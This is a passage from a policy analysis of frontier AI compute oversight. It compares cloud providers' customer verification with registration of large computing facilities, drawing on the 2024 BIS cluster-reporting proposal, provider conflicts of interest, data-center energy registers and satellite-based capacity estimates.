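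All of this was in the prospectus more than three weeks before trading began. Amazon's and Google's stakes would also have been too small to make either company a beneficial owner under Egan and Heim's definition. The main objection is that a provider learns who owns its customer from the customer, so its report would only repeat that information later. Oracle might notice for itself, before any shares changed hands, if people from another company took over the administrators' logins at Abilene. But the new owner could avoid this by keeping the old administrators.

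A provider has better reason to report on a lab that sublets its capacity. Egan and Heim wanted providers to investigate sublessors, and a lab that owes money for machines it can't fill has an incentive to sublet them. The public learned the terms on which SpaceX rented out its Colossus clusters largely because SpaceX was selling shares and had to publish those terms. A private lab that sublet part of its campus would have no such duty, and neither state law requires information about subletting.

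Oracle might not notice if OpenAI let another company use its servers. OpenAI probably controls the servers' operating systems, so it could give that company logins without opening a new Oracle account. Oracle might see traffic to unfamiliar addresses, but a site that serves ChatGPT users has plenty of that. A rule requiring labs to declare their subtenants would get the information from the labs, which know who their subtenants are.

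### A second set of figures

A provider's records could also be used to check what a lab says about its own training. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits in which the provider estimates the computation in each of a customer's jobs, adds up the estimates and compares the total with the chip-hours it billed.

A supplier's filing has already included information missing from a lab's published figures. Augment pointed out that a competitor's filing had disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract before Anthropic filed its own prospectus.

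Computation is harder to check than money. If OpenAI said it had trained a model at Abilene in 30 days with 10²⁶ operations, Oracle's total for the campus would not contradict it. At the rate that Heim and colleagues assumed, the whole campus could perform about 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, and OpenAI could have used the remaining operations to answer users, run experiments or train a second model. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much computation as the final training run.

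The total can therefore expose a lab only if it overstates its computing use, but a lab trying to stay below a legal threshold would understate it. To catch an understatement, Oracle would have to report on individual jobs, using its records of which servers exchanged data and for how long. Its contract with OpenAI may forbid such reports unless a law overrides it.

Most labs also rent from several providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests a platform on which providers would share information, though Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law could hinder this. The problem is smaller when the customer is well known, because a regulator could ask Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX separately how much computing Anthropic had used and add up the answers, without the four competitors sharing information with each other.

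Such totals would also pose little risk to privacy. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the objection that customer checks on clouds conflict with privacy rules. That objection is reasonable where a provider has thousands of small customers, but no one could learn anything about ChatGPT's users from the number of chips OpenAI used in March.

The provider's records might be most useful to the embedded evaluators. METR's staff can examine the models they know about, but they can less easily be sure that there are no others. If Amazon's records showed 100,000 chips working on one job for a month, and Anthropic had not mentioned that job, METR would know to ask about it.

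### Notice of a large run

Egan and Heim proposed that providers count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of a threshold. They expected most customers to be far below the threshold or far above it. At full speed, Abilene would set off both warnings and pass a threshold of 10²⁶ operations within a week. After that, the provider could not tell from the count whether OpenAI had started an unusual run.

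A notice would be useful only if it concerned a single job, such as one that occupied more than half of the campus for longer than a week. Until January 2025, Executive Order 14110 required the labs themselves to report this kind of information to the government. The main duties in the two state laws don't replace that requirement, so a notice from Oracle could give a government information it now lacks.

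The strongest objection is that a lab can split a run among providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A lab could synchronise even less often to hide the pattern better. OpenAI would probably not give up the speed of a single large cluster just to avoid a notice. But labs also have commercial reasons to spread their work, and a provider that knows its customer rents from others would have no reason to be suspicious if it saw only part of a run.

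Any threshold would also go out of date, because better algorithms let a lab reach the same capability with less computation. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the government to review it regularly.

### Another company that can stop the machines

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a regulator could order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules. The provider can turn off the servers through its management plane without the lab's cooperation, which would matter most if the lab had lost control of its own systems. If intruders took over Anthropic's administrator accounts, for example, Amazon could isolate New Carlisle without using those accounts.

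In almost any other emergency, an order to the lab would work better than an order to its provider. Anthropic can stop one training run and leave the rest of its work alone, which Amazon would struggle to do without Anthropic's help. The power to order a provider to disconnect a lab is also open to abuse. In the supply-chain case, Anthropic could take the government to court. If officials had been able to order its providers to disconnect it, its machines might have been off for months before the judge ruled.

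Shutting down Anthropic's machines would not depend on verifying the customer, because Amazon already knows which machines Anthropic uses. The government would need a law that let it order the shutdown and gave a quick way to appeal.

### Providers that own part of their customers

The argument so far assumes that the provider would report honestly, but several providers own shares in the labs they would report on. Anthropic expected Amazon to hold 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after its share sale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The opening price briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). At that price, Amazon's stake would be worth about $290 billion and Google's about $270 billion.

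The shares generally carry no votes, so neither company can use them to direct Anthropic. But they give both companies a reason not to report problems at Anthropic to a regulator. Anthropic's ten-year commitment to AWS comes to about $10 billion a year. A 3.5 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon about as much as losing a year of those payments. A report that led a regulator to halt a training run could easily cause a fall that large.

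Amazon told Fortune (2026) that its investment is separate from its commercial relationship with Anthropic. Both affect Amazon's profits, though different teams may well handle them. Amazon (2026) said its net income fell in the third quarter mainly because it had made $9.5 billion, before tax, on its Anthropic investments a year earlier. The financing contracts connect investment and commercial relationship more directly. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue targets, and part of Amazon's money depends on milestones for computing capacity.

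Microsoft depends on OpenAI mostly for revenue. OpenAI reportedly brought it $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September, about 11 percent of its total revenue and more than Xbox did (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden 2026) describes an analysis of how much of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion in unpaid bills (Prior 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). Microsoft also owns a large part of OpenAI, a stake Siegler put at 32.5 percent before OpenAI's later share sales diluted it.

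Oracle depends on OpenAI's payments at Abilene, and such dependence is common across the industry. The Decoder reported in the spring that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for roughly half of the $2 trillion in future revenue that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had under contract.

But some operators compete with their customers. Anthropic's filing describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and SpaceX is also a competitor. A competitor might be too quick to call a customer's work suspicious, or might use a duty to monitor as an excuse to study how the customer trains its models.

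These conflicts matter much less when a provider reports numbers than when it reports judgements. A provider that understated the chip-hours it had sold to a lab would have to falsify its bills, which its auditors check. But it would be hard to prove that a provider should have found a training run suspicious. A government that wants reports from providers should therefore ask for quantities and dates, not opinions.

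### Banks report on good customers too

Supporters of customer verification can reply that banks also profit from their customers and report on them anyway. The history Egan and Heim recount partly supports this. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Banks were no more independent of their customers than before, but they now had more to lose by not reporting.

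A penalty could work on Oracle or Amazon as it does on banks, but the two cases differ in other ways. A bank with many customers can afford to lose one, while Oracle would be reporting on the only known user of a campus it has to pay for whether or not that user stays. US law also forbids banks from telling customers that they have been reported. A report on OpenAI's training runs at Abilene would be hard to keep secret, because OpenAI could quickly guess who had been able to make it.

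Banks also see the money that the government wants to trace. They must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, which most of their customers seldom make. Oracle, by contrast, sees chip-hours, which are only loosely related to what a model can do, and OpenAI would exceed almost any reporting threshold every week.

The comparison with banking may fit better if the lab is treated as the bank. The government is concerned with what happens inside the lab, as it is with what happens inside a bank, and bank supervisors send examiners into banks. Anthropic made the same comparison when it likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners, although METR is a private organisation that Anthropic invited in. A regulator that followed the banking model would send its own examiners into OpenAI and use Oracle's bills to check whether OpenAI had told them about every large run.

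## Registering the facility instead of checking the customer

Facility registration is a duty to declare a large computing site to an authority, whoever owns or uses it. Oracle's bills can help a regulator check on OpenAI because Oracle supplies OpenAI with computing. Microsoft has no such supplier when it trains its own models at Fairwater, and Anthropic may have none at the sites where it leases the chips, rents the halls and hires a contractor to run them. Registration would cover all of these sites. The authority doesn't have to work out whether a lab rents or owns its computing, because the duty depends on what the building contains.

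Registration is less demanding than licensing because the company has to tell the authority about the site but doesn't need permission to build or run it.

### Size, filer, contents and inspection

Lawmakers would have to decide how large a site must be before the duty applies. A threshold in megawatts is the easiest to enforce because the utility already meters the site, but it doesn't distinguish web servers from AI chips. A threshold in AI chips does, but it goes out of date with each new generation. A threshold in operations per second measures computing power most closely. It would have to specify how many bits each number has, because a chip can typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

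Who files matters more at a campus than at an ordinary data center, because the knowledge is spread across several companies. Crusoe knows where the Abilene buildings are and how much power they can take, but Oracle knows which chips are in them. A fund that owns leased chips may know little beyond their serial numbers and the rent. For most campuses the cluster operator is the best single filer, since it has to know the chips, network and power to run the cluster. If a lab runs its own machines, the lab would file.

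A useful declaration would give the location, the power capacity, the type and number of chips, any fast links to other sites, and the companies that own and run each layer. It could also list the main users, which would restore a little customer verification with almost no effort at a single-tenant campus. For example, the declaration for Crusoe's Childress campus would identify its user, which is still unknown.

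Without a right to inspect, the authority would have only the company's word. An inspector could check the number of chips without seeing any code or data. At Abilene, that would mean walking past about 5,500 racks.

### The American cluster rule that never took effect

The United States came close to having such a register. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large-scale computing cluster to report it, including its location and total computing power. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to collect this information every quarter (Federal Register, 2024).

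A cluster counted as large if its machines were connected by data-center networking faster than 300 gigabits a second and its theoretical peak for AI training exceeded 10²⁰ operations a second. The peak had to be calculated "without sparsity", which means leaving out the speedup chips get from skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's data sheets normally include that speedup, which doubles the figure.

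A company that exceeded the threshold for clusters or for training runs would have emailed BIS each quarter, listing what it had done and what it planned to do in the next six months. BIS would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS thought that no more than 15 companies exceeded either threshold, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year.

Under the six-month horizon, Commerce would have learned of the cluster in the first Abilene building more than five months before it was fully running. Epoch AI dates the building's full operation to about 26 September 2025, and a notice due on 15 April 2025 had to include everything planned until 15 October.

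The order's three verbs, acquire, develop and possess, also cover most of the contracts that complicate customer verification. Oracle acquired the machines at Abilene, so it would have filed. Amazon would have filed for New Carlisle, and Microsoft for both Fairwater sites, including the share Microsoft uses itself. Where an investment vehicle buys chips and leases them to a lab that runs them, the vehicle acquires the cluster and the lab possesses it. Both might have to file, but BIS could resolve a duplicate filing more easily than a missing one. Landlords such as QTS would probably have had nothing to report, since they hold no machines.

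The proposal still had weaknesses, because it placed the duty on people and companies, not strictly on sites. "Covered U.S. persons" meant organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, plus citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States. A foreign company that owned a cluster in Texas directly, without an American subsidiary, might not have been covered.

The proposal also required a company to report a cluster when it acquired, developed or came into possession of one, and a change of user is none of these. When SpaceX gave Anthropic the use of Colossus 1, the owner stayed the same, so it isn't clear that anyone would have had to report the change. Anthropic would have had to report any training run there above 10²⁶ operations, but under a separate duty. The executive order required companies to report the location and computing power of each cluster,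 but the topics that the rule listed for BIS's follow-up questions were all about models. The list was open-ended, so BIS could have asked about more.

BIS collected some information once, in January 2024, through a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the kind of powerful model the order covered. A year later President Trump revoked the order, and AGORA's archived copy of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists the rule as proposed and never finalised. The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand reports from companies and inspect their premises. A later president could use the act in the same way, as long as Congress keeps it in force.

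### How far Abilene is over the line

Epoch AI estimates Abilene's peak at 2.02 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second, so

2.02 × 10²¹ ÷ 10²⁰ ≈ 20.

The campus has about twenty times the computing power that would have triggered a report, or about fifteen times counting only the six buildings Oracle has confirmed. The reporting threshold equals about 50,500 H100 chips, or about 20,000 of the newer chips at Abilene.

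The rule didn't name a precision, so how far Abilene exceeds the threshold depends on which one is used. Epoch AI uses 8-bit arithmetic because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs do, and it leaves out sparsity, as the rule required. If BIS had counted 16-bit operations instead, Abilene would be at roughly ten times the threshold. The campus would exceed the threshold at any precision plausible for AI training.

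The other three sites are also well over. The last column in the table shows how much IT power each site needs to reach 10²⁰ operations a second with the chips it has.

| Site | Peak, 8-bit operations a second | Multiple of the 2024 threshold | IT power at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 2.02 × 10²¹ | 20 | 41 MW |
| New Carlisle | 1.62 × 10²¹ | 16 | 64 MW |
| Mount Pleasant | 0.88 × 10²¹ | 9 | 42 MW |
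| Fayetteville | 1.52 × 10²¹ | 15 | 42 MW |

New Carlisle differs from the others because of its chips. Microsoft's planned buildings at Abilene, with 672 megawatts and Nvidia's Rubin chips, would reach the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second at about 23 megawatts. As chips improve, a threshold in operations per second therefore catches smaller and smaller buildings, while a threshold in megawatts lets more and more computing go uncaught. Fifty megawatts of New Carlisle's chips fall just short of 10²⁰ operations per second, while fifty megawatts of Rubin chips would provide more than twice that.

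### Registers that already exist, mostly for electricity

Governments have begun to require declarations from data centers, but usually because of their effect on the grid, on water or on essential services.

The EU's reporting scheme applies to data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. Each year, operators report data such as energy use, water use and server capacity to a European database. The Commission publishes totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. The scheme covers enterprise, colocation and co-hosting data centers, so a lab in Europe that ran its own machines in its own building would have to report just as a cloud company does. Data centers used only for defence or civil protection are exempt.

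The UK made data centers part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which brings government help in an emergency but does not by itself create a register. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would put larger data centers under security regulation. As introduced, it applied to data centers of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. The bill therefore distinguishes between sites that serve customers and those that don't, but AI campuses are large enough to exceed both thresholds.

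American states act mostly through electricity law. A 2025 Texas law requires customers seeking 75 megawatts or more to tell the utility whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. Microsoft's buildings at Abilene would be well over that size if they drew their power from the grid. In Ohio, the utility AEP requires large new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they request, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. These rules target developers who reserve power for projects that may never be built. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reported in September that more states and utilities were adopting such rules, although public opposition to data centers was complicating the work.

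The federal government is moving towards something closer to a national register. On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, proposed a yearly survey of every data center of 1 megawatt or more. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the survey would have 1,400 filers, and the agency wants to replace estimates of power use with figures from each facility. Comments close on 26 January 2027. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), adds that the survey would start in 2027 and cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling.

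The same report describes two other measures in which, unlike with most registers, utilities do the filing. The federal energy regulator has approved a requirement for utilities to enter customers of 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads, including on the PJM grid, which serves much of the eastern United States. Congress also passed a bill on 1 December that has the energy statistics agency add computing sites to its existing Form 861. A utility has no stake in the lab and can read the meter, so it is an unusually independent source. But a campus with its own power plant could show the utility only part of its demand. The Energy Department also wants PJM to follow projects over time. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) quotes the department's filing as calling for a way to "continuously track" whether a project opens, shrinks or is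 cancelled.

Several bills would go beyond electricity. The broadest is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March to stop data center construction until Congress passes other laws on AI. It defines a data center by its site, power and cooling, "regardless of whether the site is a single-occupant or multi-occupant facility", so the definition doesn't depend on whether the computing is rented. The Energy Department would publish a quarterly report on each site, including "all financial vehicles" involved in running it, and could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. At Abilene, the reports would identify the companies that hold the buildings and any that hold the chips. The bill requires the reports to cover details such as noise levels and cooling chemicals, but not the number of chips or the name of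 the lab.

Senator Josh Hawley's bill is closer to a licence. According to the summary in congress.wiki's *GRID Act* (2026), data centers already on the grid could keep running for up to ten years, but only if they obtained a yearly federal certificate that they do not raise other customers' bills, or made payments to offset the increase. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require operators to submit data on electricity and water. Representative LaMonica McIver's *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) concerns disclosure before construction, and the steps it covers include signing a long-term lease or a power contract. That is early enough to cover a build-to-suit campus while its future user is still negotiating.

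The bills most concerned with dangerous AI focus less on facilities. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise a bill that would create an agency to monitor frontier systems, but they mention no register of clusters. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes another bill that would set up a public register of frontier models, which is closer to New York's registration of developers. The strictest rule is in a draft treaty proposed in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. Governments would bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents under international monitoring. The 2024 American threshold was about 3,000 times higher.

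### Checking a declaration from outside

If a company declared a false figure, outsiders might be able to catch it, because Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of large sites without any company's help. It finds a site through news, permits or satellite photographs and looks for a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. Identifying one site sometimes helps it find another, as when its researchers recognised the shapes of Amazon's Indiana buildings on a large patch of cleared land in Madison County, Mississippi.

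To estimate power, they count the cooling units and the fans on each one. A statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then gives the likely capacity per unit, and

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The estimate of computing power comes last and is the least direct. Unless a company has named its chips, Epoch AI infers them from which chips the owner was buying about a quarter earlier.

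The method can be accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. At Abilene, six separate sources put the total power of each building, including cooling, between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

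Estimates of a campus's power can also be badly wrong. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Wisconsin site, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, about four times what it now lists for the IT equipment in the building that is running. It noticed the error because the figure was absurd for a building of that size, and a smaller error might have gone unnoticed. Analysts also disagree about which campuses reached a gigawatt first. Data Center Richness points out in *Data Centers 2026* that Epoch AI puts New Carlisle first, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

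The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with satellite images of two sites, xAI's Colossus in Memphis and a data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. It found mismatches, and it proposes imagery as one check on future AI agreements. It also reports a more sceptical view from Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, a co-author of both main proposals for customer verification. They argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from space.

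Each side is right about a different kind of false declaration. A company would struggle to hide a whole campus because chillers are hard to conceal, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes. It could understate a campus's power moderately with much less risk of being caught. Epoch AI's estimates are usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4, so an operator with 1,000 megawatts that declared 750 would often go undetected. The check would be even weaker at an Amazon site with no visible chillers.

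An operator's hardest lie to detect would be about the type of chip it uses. Judging by Epoch AI's projection for Microsoft's new Abilene buildings, Rubin chips do about 1.8 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per megawatt as the chips already on the campus. An operator that installed Rubin chips but declared the older type could conceal more than two-fifths of its computing power, and its buildings, chillers and electricity bill would still match the declaration. Only a visit or the chip maker's sales records would expose the lie.

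Small sites escape registration entirely. Epoch AI estimates that its records cover 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Many of the data centers it misses are probably below 100 megawatts.

### Four objections

A lab can train one model at several sites. Microsoft's Fairwater network exists partly for this purpose, and its two sites together have about 24 times the computing power of the threshold proposed in 2024. Export law already treats some linked data centers as one. The 2024 proposal was less clear, because its introduction refers to machines connected by "networking" above 300 gigabits a second, while the text of the rule has "data center networking". It is debatable whether a fibre link between Wisconsin and Georgia qualifies. Microsoft would have had to report both sites anyway, since each is far over the threshold. The loophole is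 more serious for sites near the threshold. Abilene's 32 data halls average about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second each, which is under the threshold. If an operator joined such halls with slower links, it could argue that it had 32 small clusters and nothing to declare. The rule also didn't specify whether to count the speed of a single cable or of all the cables between two machines. A register could fix most of this if it counted everything one operator runs on a site, whatever the network, and included a list of fast links to other sites. It would still miss a training run spread thinly over ordinary internet connections, though such a run would be slow.

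Some of the largest sites, reportedly including Project Rainier's, mostly run inference for users. A register based on capacity would list New Carlisle exactly as if it were training a new model all day. But Anthropic reportedly trains models there in the evenings, which shows how quickly chips can switch between inference and training. A government that left out inference sites would leave out machines that could start a training run within hours. It makes more sense to register the capacity and treat what the machines are doing as a separate question, since a facility register can't show that.

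A list of the most important computing sites in a country would be valuable to spies and saboteurs. BIS called the information it wanted extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to store it, but proposed to receive the notices by email. The Defense Production Act forbids publishing the information unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence, but this does not protect it from theft. The objection is weaker for locations, since the Federation of American Scientists prints the coordinates of several sites and the Atlanta newspaper found Microsoft's site from occupancy records. It is much stronger for the network links, the number of chips and the security arrangements. A regulator could reduce the danger by having companies keep those details on their premises for inspectors to read, instead of collecting them in one database.

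A threshold for clusters would become outdated, as thresholds for training runs do. In 2024 BIS expected at most a handful of large companies to exceed the line, and a single building at Abilene is now at two and a half times that level. If the authority never raised the threshold, the register would fill up with ordinary clouds, but if it raised the threshold in step with the largest clusters, it could miss sites that better algorithms had made as capable as last year's largest. BIS was supposed to update its figures as the technology changed, so at least someone had the job. Setting the line too low does less harm with a register than with a rule about customers, because it only adds a few forms. The EU, which sets its line at 500 kilowatts, has evidently accepted the extra paperwork.

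### Which cases each approach would catch

The table compares the two duties. It assumes that customer verification covers American customers too and that the registration form includes users and links. Commerce's 2024 proposal for customer verification in effect did not cover American customers.

| Case | Checking the customer | Registering the facility |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trains at Abilene | A name that everyone knows | Location, chips and power, from Oracle |
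| Microsoft trains its own model at Fairwater | Nothing, as there is no customer | Both sites and their capacity, but not Microsoft's share |
| Anthropic runs leased chips in rented halls | Perhaps nothing, as there may be no provider | The site, from Anthropic or the chips' owner |
| An unnamed company takes the Childress campus | Nothing from the landlord, who sells no computing | The company's name, before the site opens |
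| SpaceX rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic | The new customer, at once | The new user, if a change of user must be reported |
| One run spans two linked campuses | The account, if a customer owns the run | Two entries and the link between them |
| A shell company rents 2,000 chips in a shared cloud | Possibly the people behind it | Nothing, as the site is already on the list under the provider's name |
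| OpenAI sublets some of its servers | Little, as OpenAI controls the logins | Nothing, unless OpenAI tells Oracle |
| A site switches from inference to training | Possibly, from telemetry | Nothing |
| A company secretly builds a cluster for itself | Nothing | Nothing at first, but failing to declare it is an offence |

Registration is most useful where there is no customer to verify, which is the case for some of the largest clusters. It is least useful for detecting shell companies that rent from a cloud, because a cloud with thousands of customers would appear in the register as a single entry. Shell companies are the kind of customer Egan and Heim had in mind when they borrowed customer checks from banking.

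The least obvious use of a registration duty is against secret clusters. Without one, a company that builds a secret cluster may be breaking no rule, and a researcher who photographs new chillers in a cleared field can report only that somebody has built something. If registration were required, the same photograph of an unregistered site would be evidence of an offence, and the authority could then ask the landowner, the utility and the chip supplier who was behind the site.
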